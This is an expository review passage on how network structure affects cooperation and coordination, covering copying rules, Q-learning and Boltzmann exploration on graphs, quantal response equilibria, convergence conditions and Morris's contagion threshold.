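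Allen and colleagues found that small changes to a graph with unequal degrees can greatly change the threshold. On a star, every walk alternates between the hub and a leaf, so t₁ equals t₃ and cooperation can't gain an advantage. Joining two large stars by their hubs lowers the threshold from infinity to 2.5. Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 nodes. A high enough ratio favoured cooperation on 71% of them, but the threshold was always above the graph's average degree. Graphs with the same list of degrees can have different thresholds.

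Cooperation does best where agents have strong ties to one partner. On many graphs, the threshold for cooperation is roughly one divided by the average probability that an agent's chosen neighbour would choose it in return. Consider a complete graph of 100 agents in which each agent has an edge of weight m to one partner and edges of weight 1 to everyone else. Cooperation is impossible unless m exceeds 12. The threshold is about 4.1 at m = 100 and about 1.2 at m = 1,000, even though every agent still has 99 neighbours. Counting neighbours can therefore be misleading in real networks. In data on Grevy's zebras, the network of all observed associations behaved like a well-mixed population, while a version that weighted preferred companions more heavily could favour cooperation. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) summarises such effects in an "effective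 degree" for graphs whose nodes all have the same total edge weight.

*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) compares two graphs of 50 nodes and concludes that a lower threshold isn't enough to determine which graph is better for cooperation. The threshold is the ratio at which selection starts to favour cooperation, but it doesn't measure how strongly selection favours it above that ratio.

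### How local competition cancels the benefit

Clustering directs help towards other cooperators, but it also makes those cooperators compete with the helper and one another. In *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, Grafen calculated both effects on a ring. Inclusive fitness is a biological measure of an act's effect on everyone's expected number of descendants, weighted by their relatedness to the actor. Relatedness is 1 for the actor itself and 0 for an agent no more like the actor than the population average.

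The table uses Grafen's formulas with N = 100 to show how one cooperator's behaviour changes the expected number of descendants of the agents around it. It omits a common factor of 1/N.

| Steps from the cooperator | Relatedness | Effect on each agent, death–birth | Effect on each agent, birth–death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −c | −b − 2c |
| 1 | 0.94 | b/4 | b + c |
| 2 | 0.88 | c/2 | −b/2 |
| 3 | 0.83 | −b/4 | 0 |

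There are two agents at each distance except zero. Summed over all agents, the effects under each rule come to zero, because every place one agent gains is lost by another. Weighted by relatedness, they add up to about 0.058b − 0.118c under death–birth updating, which is positive when b/c exceeds 2.04. Under birth–death updating, the total is about −0.001b − 0.119c. As the ring grows, b's contribution to this total approaches zero relative to c's.

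The benefit cancels out under birth–death updating because a neighbour that receives b is more likely to reproduce, and half of its offspring replace the helper. The other half replace the agent on the neighbour's other side, which is also related to the helper. Under death–birth updating, only half of the benefit is lost. When the helper dies, its two neighbours compete for the empty node, and the help doesn't affect which of them wins because both received b, but when another agent dies, the help improves a neighbour's chances of filling the node.

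In *Altruism in viscous populations* (1992), Peter Taylor modelled a population in which offspring settle near their parents and each generation dies before the next one breeds. Limited movement makes neighbours more related, but it also increases competition between relatives by exactly enough to cancel the advantage this relatedness gives altruists. Assortment alone is therefore not enough for cooperation to spread. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that death–birth updating avoids full cancellation because agents compete over a greater distance than they help.

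Grafen disagrees with Ohtsuki and colleagues about how to explain the rule b/c > k. Ohtsuki and colleagues noted its similarity to Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping a relative if b/c exceeds one divided by relatedness, and they treated 1/k as a measure of social relatedness. But on a large ring, relatedness between neighbours is close to 1, not 1/2, and the factor of two comes from local competition. Grafen's calculation still gives the same threshold. He also considers the ring model too special to have much biological significance in itself.

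### Hubs

The largest reported gains in cooperation come from graphs with hubs. In *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005), Santos and Pacheco simulated social dilemmas on such graphs and found much more cooperation than on regular graphs. Each agent added up its payoffs over all its neighbours, and selection was strong.

Suppose, for example, that b = 3 and c = 1, and that half of a hub's 50 neighbours cooperate. A cooperating hub earns 25 and a defecting hub earns 75. An agent with four neighbours can earn at most 12, so both hubs look successful to the agents around them. If each hub's neighbours all copy it, the cooperating hub's payoff rises to 100 and the defecting hub's falls to 0. With no cooperating neighbours left, the defecting hub becomes likely to copy another agent, while the cooperating hub becomes harder to displace.

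The mechanism depends on hubs earning more because they play more games. If fitness depends instead on the average payoff per neighbour, the cooperating hub starts at 0.5 and can reach at most 2. A defector with four neighbours, three of them cooperators, earns an average of 2.25, so the hub's neighbours may have no reason to copy it.

Costs for maintaining links have a similar effect. If each link costs an agent 1, the cooperating hub's initial payoff falls from 25 to −25. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Naoki Masuda (2007) found that even a fairly small cost removed the advantage of unequal degrees. Agents with few links then earned more and led the spread of strategies. On a regular graph, the cost lowers everyone's payoff by the same amount, so it hardly matters.

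Strong selection also seems to be important. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* notes that the hub result holds when game payoffs determine fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues also added up payoffs, but under weak selection their graphs with hubs still needed a ratio of at least about k. With averaged payoffs, hubs can help under weak selection on some graphs. When Allen and colleagues linked the hubs of many large stars to one another, the threshold fell to 1.5, below the average degree of 2. None of their random graphs had a threshold as low relative to its average degree, so hubs alone don't guarantee an advantage.

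### Where a graph can reduce cooperation

The snowdrift game is named after two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Either can clear it, which gives both drivers a benefit b. A driver who shovels alone bears the full cost c, while two who shovel together bear c/2 each. If neither shovels, both get 0. The best choice is to shovel if the other driver doesn't and to wait if the other does.

Doebeli and Hauert explain that a well-mixed population settles at a share of cooperators of 1 − c/(2b − c), which is one third when b = 5 and c = 4. Agents then earn about 1.7 on average, although each would earn 3 if everyone cooperated.

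Cooperation survives in the snowdrift game without a graph, and adding one can reduce it. In the lattice simulations in Hauert and Doebeli's *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (2004), cooperators were often rarer than in a well-mixed population, and they could disappear altogether when the cost of cooperating was high.

For example, cooperation dies out on a ring with b = 5 and c = 4 if agents copy a neighbour only when it earns more. A defector next to a cooperator earns at least 5, while a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 4 (3 from a cooperating neighbour and 1 from the defector), so no defector ever copies a cooperator. In a well-mixed population, rare cooperators do well because most defectors meet only defectors and earn nothing. On the ring, those defectors have no cooperating neighbour to copy, and the defectors that do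 have one already earn more than it does.

Again, the result depends on the update rule. Under death–birth updating on the same ring, when a defector at the border dies, a cooperator earning 4 and a defector earning 0 compete for its place. When a cooperator at the border dies, a cooperator earning 6 and a defector earning 5 compete. The cooperator has the better chance in both cases, so the border between long blocks tends to move towards the defectors. On regular graphs of degree 4, the approximation of Ohtsuki and colleagues implies that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if b/c exceeds 1.1, compared with 1.5 in a large well-mixed population.

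### More players, changing games and strong selection

The border calculation also works for some games with more than two players. Suppose each agent on a ring is the centre of a group that includes its two neighbours, so every agent belongs to three groups. Cooperators contribute 1 to each group's pot, which is multiplied by z and shared equally among the three members. The cooperator at the border earns 2z − 3 and the defector at the border earns z. The next cooperator in from the border earns 8z/3 − 3, and the next defector in earns z/3. Under death–birth updating, the neighbours of the agent that dies compete to fill its place. Whichever border agent dies, the cooperating neighbour earns more than the defecting one if z > 1.8. Birth–death updating requires z > 3, which is also the threshold above which an agent gains by contributing when there is no graph.

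Recent work has extended the coalescence method to cases where the game or the basis of comparison changes. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) studies games that can change over time on weighted graphs under death–birth updating. It derives a threshold for b/c by tracing ancestries in groups of three as well as in pairs. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) adds social comparison and allows any starting arrangement of cooperators. The threshold is again a ratio of two quantities that depend on the graph, here calculated from the expected time that pairs of agents spend cooperating simultaneously.

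Both derive their thresholds for weak selection, as does most theory on this subject, according to *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*. The weak-selection formula of Allen and colleagues remained accurate in simulations where cooperation reduced fitness by 2.5%. For arbitrary selection strength, Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient general method can determine which strategy succeeds on a given graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Exact answers under strong selection are therefore available mainly for simple graphs such as the ring, and other cases require simulation.

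## What reinforcement learners settle on when they play their neighbours

When agents copy one another, a strategy spreads if the agents using it earn more than the agents they compete with. An agent that learns from its own rewards instead tries out its actions on its neighbours and comes to prefer whichever has earned it more, without seeing what anyone else earns. Such an agent has no reason to cooperate even when surrounded by cooperators, because defecting would earn it more. Simulations of these learners still produce some cooperation, but most of it seems to come from random exploration and from games in which cooperators give up little reward.

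### Q-learning and the Boltzmann rule

Write Q_i for a Q-learning agent's current estimate of the reward from action i. In the version that Leonte and colleagues study, the agent updates all its estimates after each round:

Q_i(t + 1) = (1 − α) Q_i(t) + α r_i(t).

Here r_i(t) is the total reward that action i would bring against the neighbours' current strategies. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast new rewards replace old ones. With α = 0.4, an old estimate of 1 and a new reward of 2 give a new estimate of 1.4.

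The agent then chooses action i with probability

x_i = exp(Q_i / T) / Σ_j exp(Q_j / T).

This formula is the Boltzmann rule, and T is the exploration rate. If an agent estimates that defection has a payoff 1 higher than cooperation, it cooperates 38% of the time at T = 2, 27% of the time at T = 1, and almost never at T = 0.1.

A differential equation approximates the process when each learning step is small:

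dx_i/dt = x_i [ r_i − Σ_j x_j r_j + T Σ_j x_j ln(x_j / x_i) ].

Without the term in T, this is the replicator equation, with the probabilities of one agent's actions in place of the shares of strategies in a population. Learning then works like selection among that agent's actions. The term in T favours rarely used actions and grows without limit as x_i approaches zero, so no action ever disappears.

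### Quantal response equilibrium

Learning settles when every agent's action probabilities fit the Boltzmann rule with the true rewards in place of the estimates. Game theorists call this state a quantal response equilibrium. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, where agents use only best replies to what the others do, worse actions keep a positive probability, which shrinks as the gap between their reward and the best action's grows relative to T. The equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as T falls to zero, and at very high T agents choose almost at random.

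*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that this state, a quantal response equilibrium, is also a Nash equilibrium of a modified game. In that game, each agent receives its usual payoff plus T times the entropy of its own strategy, −Σ_i x_i ln x_i. Entropy measures how random a strategy is. With two actions, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always does the same thing to about 0.69 for one that tosses a coin. An exploring learner therefore ends up behaving as if it had a mis-specified objective that values randomness, even though it estimates only its own material payoff.

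Other learning rules can lead to the same equilibria. In *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that favour actions that would have earned more than their past choices. Each node of the graph holds a very large population instead of a single agent. They proved that differences between agents in the same population fade and that the learning process comes to resemble Q-learning. The process converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium in a class of competitive games, but only to a connected set of such equilibria in a class of cooperative games.

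### When learning converges

Learners may also never settle on a strategy. Each agent's rewards change as its neighbours learn, so in a game like rock–paper–scissors the agents' strategies can cycle or change chaotically.

Leonte and colleagues proved a condition that rules this out when every edge carries the same game. If each agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > δλ,

there is exactly one quantal response equilibrium, and the learning dynamics reach it from any starting point. The number δ depends on the game and λ on the graph.

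Leonte and colleagues call δ the intensity of identical interests. It is calculated from a matrix with one player's actions as rows and the other's as columns, where each entry is the total the two partners earn from that pair of actions. δ is the spectral norm of this matrix, meaning the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every total is zero, so δ = 0 and any positive T is enough.

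The number λ is the spectral radius of the graph, the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix. It lies between the average degree and the highest degree, and on a regular graph it equals the degree k. For 100 nodes, it is 2 on a ring and 99 on the complete graph. On a star it is only √99, or about 9.9, even though the hub has 99 neighbours.

In the proof, the entropy bonus, which rewards exploration, pulls each agent towards a single best strategy with a strength of at least T. Changes in the neighbours' strategies can push the agents away from the equilibrium with a strength of at most δλ. Hussain and colleagues had earlier given a threshold half as high, ½δλ. The newer proof covers games in which the two ends of an edge have different payoffs and either agent may be at either end. In a symmetric game such as the donation game, the lower threshold is enough.

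For a random graph in which each pair of N agents has an edge with probability p, Leonte and colleagues derived an upper limit on λ. With a probability of at least 1 − s,

λ ≤ (N − 1)p + √[2(N − 1)p(1 − p) ln(2N/s)] + ⅔ ln(2N/s).

The leading term is the average degree. With 100 agents, an average degree of 4 and s = 0.05, the limit is 17.5. With 10,000 agents and the same average degree it rises only to 22.8, whereas on the complete graph λ would go from 99 to 9,999. The limit is far from tight for small sparse graphs, since λ is usually about 5 in the example with 100 agents. Multiplying the limit by δ gives an exploration rate that is sufficient for convergence. (The theorems for random graphs omit δ as printed, although the lemma behind them includes it.)

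Leonte and colleagues also simulated the step-by-step algorithm in runs of 4,000 rounds and looked for the lowest exploration rate at which all 50 runs converged. In one of their games, a version of rock–paper–scissors, a tie gives one player 0.5 and the other −0.3, so δ is 0.2. With p = 0.05, an exploration rate below 2 was enough for learning to converge with more than 150 agents. The condition gives about 1.7 for a typical graph of that kind with 150 agents. With p = 0.75, learning could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents. Some sparse networks of 200 agents converged at low exploration rates, whereas Sanders, Farmer and Galla had reported failures with only five agents when every agent interacted with every other.

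In networks made of several communities, the densest community sets the theoretical threshold for the exploration rate. In simulations of 200 agents in five communities, strategies varied less at the end of a run in sparsely connected communities than in dense ones. The sparse communities might therefore settle at lower exploration rates than the theorem requires.

*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by another method. It calculated how learning behaves on average across competitive games with random payoffs on regular graphs. Whether learning is stable depends on the number of neighbours per agent, not the total number of agents. The calculation is exact only when each agent has very many actions, but simulations with fewer actions agreed with it.

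### The donation game on a regular graph

Convergence does not guarantee a good outcome, because a higher T produces it partly by making every agent act more randomly. For example, in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, two partners together earn 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. The matrix of these totals, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), has a spectral norm of 1 + √2, so δ is about 2.41 and the threshold on a k-regular graph is about 2.41k.

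Cooperating costs an agent kc in each round whatever its neighbours do. The Boltzmann rule therefore gives the equilibrium directly, as a probability of cooperating of

x = 1 / (1 + exp(kc/T)).

At T = 2.41k, this is about 40%. At the lower threshold for symmetric games, 1.21k, it is 30%.

The benefit b does not appear in this formula because an agent receives b from its cooperating neighbours whichever action it takes. Under death–birth copying, by contrast, selection favours cooperation on a large regular graph if b/c exceeds k. Raising b from 2 to 200 on a lattice would move copiers well past that threshold but would not change how much the learners cooperate.

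The formula also shows that the condition of Leonte and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary. Let z = ln[x/(1 − x)] be the logarithm of an agent's odds of cooperating. The learning equation becomes

dz/dt = −kc − Tz,

which contains nothing about the neighbours. Every agent approaches the same equilibrium from any starting point at any positive T.

The threshold is high here only because of how the payoffs are written. Against a cooperating partner, an agent earns 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Subtracting 1 from both payoffs doesn't change the difference between them, so it doesn't affect what the agent learns. Each agent then gets 0 when both make the same choice; otherwise the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 1. This game is zero-sum (δ = 0), so the theorem guarantees convergence at any positive T.

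The table shows how degree affects cooperation at T = 2. It also covers agents that learn from their average reward per neighbour instead of the sum.

| Degree k | Threshold 2.41k | Cooperation, summed rewards | Cooperation, averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 27% | 38% |
| 4 | 9.7 | 12% | 38% |
| 10 | 24 | 0.7% | 38% |
| 99 | 239 | Almost 0 | 38% |

When rewards are summed, cooperation falls because an agent with more neighbours has more reward at stake while T stays the same. Playing one partner k times in each round would have the same effect as playing k neighbours once each. When rewards are averaged, the number of neighbours makes no difference. In both cases, the result does not depend on which agents the edges connect.

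At 40% cooperation, agents earn an average of 0.4 per neighbour, compared with 0 if everyone defected. An agent that switched to permanent defection would earn a further 0.4 per neighbour, so its current strategy is suboptimal in this sense, even though every agent benefits from the others' exploration. Hussain and colleagues derived a general limit on how much an agent at a quantal response equilibrium could gain by switching. The limit is T times the sum of the strategy's entropy and the logarithm of the probability of its most frequent action. In this example, the gain equals the limit.

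### A population model for regular graphs

The donation game is unusually simple, because the cost of cooperating doesn't depend on what the neighbours do. In other games, an agent's rewards depend on how many neighbours cooperate, which varies between agents and between rounds. Chu, Li and colleagues developed a model that accounts for this variation, described in *A Formal Model for Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics on Regular Graphs*.

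Their agents choose one action per round, play it against all k neighbours and learn from the average reward. The model assumes that each neighbour cooperates independently with probability x̄, the average for the whole population. The probability that exactly m of the k neighbours cooperate is then

f(m) = [k! / (m!(k − m)!)] x̄^m (1 − x̄)^(k − m).

For example, if k = 4 and x̄ = 0.4, an agent has two cooperating neighbours 35% of the time. For games with more than two actions, the multinomial distribution replaces this formula.

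An agent that has just taken action a, and has m cooperating neighbours, changes its estimate Q_a by

v_a(m) = α[r_a(m) − Q_a].

The model then follows the whole population at once. Let p(Q, t) be the density of agents that hold the set of estimates Q at time t. Agents flow through the space of possible estimates as they learn, and none appear or disappear, so the density obeys a conservation equation:

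∂p/∂t = −Σ_a Σ_m f(m) ∂[p x_a v_a(m)]/∂Q_a.

The probability x_a appears because agents update only the estimate for the action they took. Averaging x_a over all agents gives the new value of x̄, which determines f(m) for the next moment. When k is very large, the share of cooperating neighbours hardly varies, and the model reduces to an earlier one for well-mixed populations.

Chu and colleagues compared the model with simulations of 100 agents, averaged over 100 runs, on lattices and on random graphs with equal degrees. The learning rate was 0.4 and the exploration rate was T = 0.5, which they write as its inverse, β = 2. They used Nowak and May's payoffs, in which a player whose partner cooperates earns 1 by cooperating and g by defecting, and a player whose partner defects earns nothing. The model closely matched the simulations. Cooperation fell as g rose from 1 to 2, and it was lower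 at higher degrees, although degree mattered little when g was close to 1.

Much of this cooperation would arise without a graph. If k is large, a cooperator expects a payoff of x̄ and a defector gx̄, so at equilibrium x̄ = 1/[1 + exp((g − 1)x̄/T)]. With g = 1.5 and T = 0.5, about 40% of choices are cooperative. In a donation game with c = 1, averaged rewards and the same T, the figure would be 12%. The difference arises because a cooperator in the game that Chu and colleagues used gives up g − 1 for each cooperating neighbour and nothing for each defecting one. The incentive to defect therefore weakens as cooperation becomes rarer.

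Clusters don't explain the effect of degree either. The model has no clusters, because it treats neighbours as independent draws from the population, yet it reproduces the effect. When rewards are averaged, degree changes only how much an agent's reward fluctuates. If 40% of agents cooperate, a cooperator's reward averages 0.4 at any degree, but its standard deviation is about 0.35 with two neighbours and 0.05 with 99. Agents with few neighbours probably cooperate slightly more because their noisier estimates sometimes make the worse action look better.

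### Why learners gain little from clusters

The ring used earlier to explain copying (b = 3, c = 1) shows the contrast. A long block of cooperators sits next to a long block of defectors, and the table lists what the agents near the border earn now and what each would earn if it alone switched.

| Agent | Payoff now | Payoff after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one place inside its block | 4 | 6 |
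| Cooperator at the border | 1 | 3 |
| Defector at the border | 3 | 1 |
| Defector one place inside its block | 0 | −2 |

Under death–birth copying, cooperation tends to spread here. When the border defector dies, a cooperator earning 1 competes for its place with a defector earning 0. A learner instead compares only the two payoffs in its own row, and defection is better by 2 in every row. The cooperator inside the block earns more than any defector in the table, but it would earn still more by defecting, and it will learn this by exploring.

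An agent in a cluster benefits from cooperating only if its cooperation makes its neighbours more likely to cooperate. Copying has this effect, because a successful cooperator's neighbours adopt its strategy and then help it in return. When independent learners play the donation game, nothing an agent does changes the difference between what its neighbours get from cooperating and from defecting. In the game that Chu and colleagues used, an agent's cooperation has the opposite effect to copying, because it makes defection more profitable for its neighbours.

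*Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini, 2024) tested the effect of the learning rule by changing it in a model by Mosleh and Rand. In the original model, agents on a regular graph learned by copying. Each game was either a one-shot donation game with b = 4 and c = 1 or a repeated game in which mutual cooperation was stable. Agents could act on intuition without knowing which game they were in, or give up some payoff to find out. The 2024 study kept this set-up, with 100 agents and between 2 and 40 neighbours each, but replaced copying with reinforcement learning. After each round, an agent compared the average payoffs of its own cooperative and defecting choices and raised the probability of the better one by 0.1, with a 5% chance of getting the direction wrong.

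When most games were one-shot, intuitive cooperation among learners stayed near 10% however many neighbours they had. Among copiers, it had been high when they had few neighbours. Cooperation spread under both rules as repeated games became more common, but having more neighbours now helped it spread instead of hindering it, as it had with copying. Learners with only two neighbours came to cooperate intuitively only when more than half of the games were repeated. Random graphs and graphs with hubs gave similar results.

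Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason for this reversal to future research. One likely cause is that an agent adjusts its probability of cooperating only if it has tried both actions in the same round. An agent with two neighbours can compare at most one game of each kind, so the result depends heavily on which neighbour happened to cooperate. An agent with 40 neighbours compares averages over many games. If this is right, more neighbours help by giving an agent more information about the two actions, and this benefit is unrelated to clustering.

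### Lattices with empty sites and moving agents

Researchers have also simulated Q-learners on large square lattices. Two recent examples use the same payoffs as Chu and colleagues, summed over up to four neighbours, and a fuller version of Q-learning in which the agent's own previous action serves as its memory. After taking action a in state s, the agent updates

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

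where the new state s′ is the action just taken, the maximum is over the next action a′, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With probability ε, the agent picks an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate.

This kind of memory gives an agent no lasting reason to cooperate. If the neighbours' behaviour stays the same, the agent's action in one round has no effect on what it can earn in the next. Cooperation and defection then differ only in their immediate reward, and defection earns more whenever at least one neighbour cooperates. Memory could matter only while the neighbours are still changing their behaviour, or if agents remembered what their neighbours had done and responded to it.

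The payoffs, however, allow a good deal of cooperation without clusters. A cooperator whose neighbours all defect earns nothing, and would earn nothing by defecting either. A chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors on a lattice is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with 50% cooperation. It would not be an equilibrium in the donation game, where each cooperator would gain 4c by defecting.

Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, left some sites of a 100 × 100 lattice empty. In the first experiments, agents stayed in place and knew only their own rewards, with α = 0.75, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with as many single-agent updates per step as the lattice has sites, and they averaged the results over ten runs. Cooperation rose with the share of empty sites, and with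 only 10% of sites occupied it hardly depended on the temptation g.

As Mangold and colleagues explain, many agents on such a sparse lattice have no neighbours and choose at random. With 10% of sites occupied, an agent's four adjacent sites are all empty with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. If half of these isolated agents cooperate, they would account for about 33 percentage points of the cooperation rate, although their cooperation helps nobody. With half of the sites occupied, only 6% of agents are isolated, and they would account for about 3 points.

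Even on a full lattice, cooperation persisted as g rose, whereas it disappears under common copying rules. Mangold and colleagues suggest that players learn that nobody earns anything if everyone defects. But an agent's table of estimates holds only its own rewards, not what happens when others change. A simpler explanation is that in this game, an agent surrounded by defectors earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects. Exploration adds about one percentage point to cooperation, since half of the random choices are cooperative.

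Next, agents could try to move to a neighbouring empty site. With g = 1.4, this option changed cooperation only slightly. Cooperation was lowest when moves rarely succeeded, either because the lattice was nearly full or because the chance of success was set low.

Clusters appeared only when Mangold and colleagues brought copying back. They removed the options to cooperate and to defect and let each agent choose between moving and copying its highest-earning neighbour, with ε raised to 0.15 and g kept at 1.4. Cooperation then vanished at almost all densities, except for a peak when agents moved slowly and about 59% of sites were occupied, roughly the density at which occupied sites first form a connected path across the lattice. At this peak, groups of copying cooperators resisted defectors, most of whom had learned to keep moving. When moves always succeeded, defectors reached the clusters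 quickly and destroyed them.

The two sets of experiments are hard to compare directly because exploration works differently in each. In the version with copying, exploration can make an agent copy or move at random, but it cannot create a cooperator once every agent defects, so cooperation never returns. In the version without copying, exploration continually produces new cooperators, which keeps cooperation above a minimum level.

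Adding a third option, to stay put and keep the current strategy, made cooperation more common at densities just below the peak. Agents that kept their strategy surrounded the copiers and shielded them from successful defectors they might otherwise have copied. The copiers gave the surrounding agents cooperative partners. This is an effect of the graph, but it depends on copying, and learning determines only when an agent copies, moves or does nothing.

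### Exploration that depends on reputation

In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) filled a 200 × 200 lattice with learners whose exploration rates varied. Each agent had a reputation between 0 and 100, which rose when it cooperated and fell when it defected. In most of their experiments reputation was also part of the reward, but in one set it affected only exploration, and agents learned from their game payoffs alone. That set used g = 1.6, α = γ = 0.8, a baseline exploration rate of 0.02 and 100,000 steps per run.

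An agent's exploration rate was

ε = 0.02^(1 + tanh(ηd)),

where d is the agent's reputation minus its neighbours' average, divided by 100, and tanh is a function that keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. With a positive η, agents with a worse reputation than their neighbours explore more and those with a better one explore less. Li and colleagues found that this increased cooperation compared with a fixed rate, and that a negative η reduced it. Cooperation rose further when low-reputation agents also gained more reputation from cooperating and high-reputation agents lost more from defecting.

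Some of this increase follows directly from the formula. With η = 1, an agent whose reputation is 50 points below its neighbours' average explores 12% of the time, so it cooperates by chance in about 6% of rounds even if it has learned to defect. At the fixed rate, it would do so in 1% of rounds. An agent 50 points above the average explores only 0.3% of the time, so if it has learned to cooperate, it rarely defects by chance. Both effects would raise total cooperation even if no agent's estimates changed. The estimates may also change, but we can't infer that from the increase in cooperation alone.

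Exploration can also produce cooperation without learning. In the runs where reputation counted towards the reward, cooperation approached 50% as the baseline exploration rate approached 1. At a rate of 1, every agent chooses at random, so cooperation would be 50% on any graph.

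## How connected groups settle on the worse of two options

In the donation game, learners defect because each earns more by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. Groups can also do badly when nobody gains by exploiting a neighbour, even if every agent responds sensibly to what it sees. Agents that need to coordinate may shift from a good convention to a poor one, which is suboptimal because another stable outcome would be better for everyone. Agents that don't know which of two options is better may stop testing the better one after some bad luck, so each uses the option that earns less.

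### Risk dominance and rare errors

In the stag hunt described earlier, a player who hunts stag while their partner hunts hare gets 0 instead of 3, and a player who hunts hare while their partner hunts stag gets 3 instead of 4. Hare is risk-dominant because a player loses more by wrongly hunting stag than by wrongly hunting hare.

Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a survey of this literature, gives the general definition. Let a be the payoff when both partners choose A, b the payoff when both choose B, c the payoff of A against B, and d the payoff of B against A. A is risk-dominant if a − d is larger than b − c, and it is the better choice once the share of partners who choose A exceeds

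q* = (b − c) / (a − d + b − c).

With hare as A, this is 1/(3 + 1), or one quarter. That matches the earlier condition that hunting stag is better only if more than three quarters of an agent's neighbours do the same.

Under a best-reply rule, each agent picks the action that would have earned it the most against its neighbours' last actions. If everyone hunts stag, everyone continues to do so. Now suppose each agent picks the wrong action with a small probability ε. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied this kind of process for a population without a graph in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993).

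With 100 agents, each has 99 possible partners, so about 25 must hunt hare by mistake at the same time before the others do better by joining them. Switching back takes 75 simultaneous errors. As ε approaches zero, 75 simultaneous errors become so much rarer than 25 that the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. But the first switch to hare can take a very long time. If ε is 1%, 25 or more of the 100 agents err in the same round about once in 10^27 rounds.

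On a ring, a single hare hunter makes up half of an agent's neighbours. Stag would then earn the agent 4 from its two games together, and hare would earn it 6. If two adjacent agents hunt hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the stag hunters on either side switch in the next round. The block grows by two agents a round and covers a ring of 100 after 49 rounds, by which time everyone's payoff per game has fallen from 4 to 3. With ε at 1%, two adjacent agents err together about once in 100 rounds. (One error can be enough if agents revise at different times, because a neighbour may switch to hare before the first agent has gone back to stag.)

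| Graph with 100 agents | Errors that turn all stag into all hare | Errors that turn all hare into all stag |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 25 | 75 |
| Ring | 2, if adjacent | At least 50 |

Returning to stag hunting is hard on a ring because any adjacent pair of hare hunters survives and spreads again, so errors have to break up every pair at once.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines what a large population does when everyone can meet everyone. When agents interact with only a few neighbours, errors can determine the outcome within a realistic time. The graph therefore changes how soon a population reaches hare, while the best-reply rule makes hare the long-run outcome on both kinds of graph.

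With more than two actions, the graph can also change which convention wins. Weidenholzer describes an example by Peyton Young in which one convention is worth 8 to each agent and another is worth 7. On a complete graph of 100 agents, it takes 38 errors to dislodge the better convention and 40 to dislodge the worse one, so the worse one wins in the long run. On a ring, the better convention can spread from a single error, and it wins.

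The prediction for the complete graph also depends on every error being equally likely. Weidenholzer illustrates an objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman with 101 agents and a q* of 2/5, where 40 errors lead to the risk-dominant convention and 60 lead away from it. If agents in the better convention are more content and err with probability ε² instead of ε, their 40 errors are as unlikely as 80 ordinary ones, and the group settles on the better convention. The same change hardly matters on the ring of stag hunters, because two errors that count as four are still far fewer than 50.

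### Morris's contagion threshold

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked which graphs let an action spread by best replies, without further errors. In his model, a finite group in an infinite population starts with the new action, and an agent adopts it if at least a share q of its neighbours use it. A graph's contagion threshold is the largest q at which some finite group can spread the action to everyone.

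For hare in the stag hunt, q is one quarter. The table compares this with Morris's thresholds.

| Graph | Contagion threshold | Does hare spread to everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1/2 | Yes |
| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 3/8 | Yes |
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 1/4 | Only if indifferent agents choose hare |
| Hierarchy with five subordinates per superior | 1/6 | No |
| Row of tightly linked groups of nine | 1/10 | No |

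In the last graph, each agent has eight neighbours in its own group and one in the group on either side. If one adjacent group hunts hare, only one of the agent's ten neighbours does, so the agent keeps hunting stag. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are also in the group. Groups of stag hunters that are more than three-quarters cohesive never switch to hare. Morris proved that contagion fails exactly when every finite starting group leaves a sufficiently cohesive group outside it.

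No graph has a threshold above one half. If agents adopt an action only when more than half of their neighbours already have, each adoption reduces the number of edges between adopters and non-adopters. That number starts finite and can't fall below zero, so the spread must stop. Under best replies, agents play stag only if at least three quarters of their neighbours do, so stag can't spread from a finite group to an infinite population on any graph, but hare can on many graphs.

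The two lattices show that more neighbours don't always make contagion harder. Morris found that the threshold is close to one half if two conditions hold. First, the number of agents within n steps must grow more slowly than exponentially, which happens when an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. Second, each newly reached agent must have roughly the same share of its neighbours among the agents already reached. The hierarchy fails the first condition and the four-neighbour lattice fails the second.

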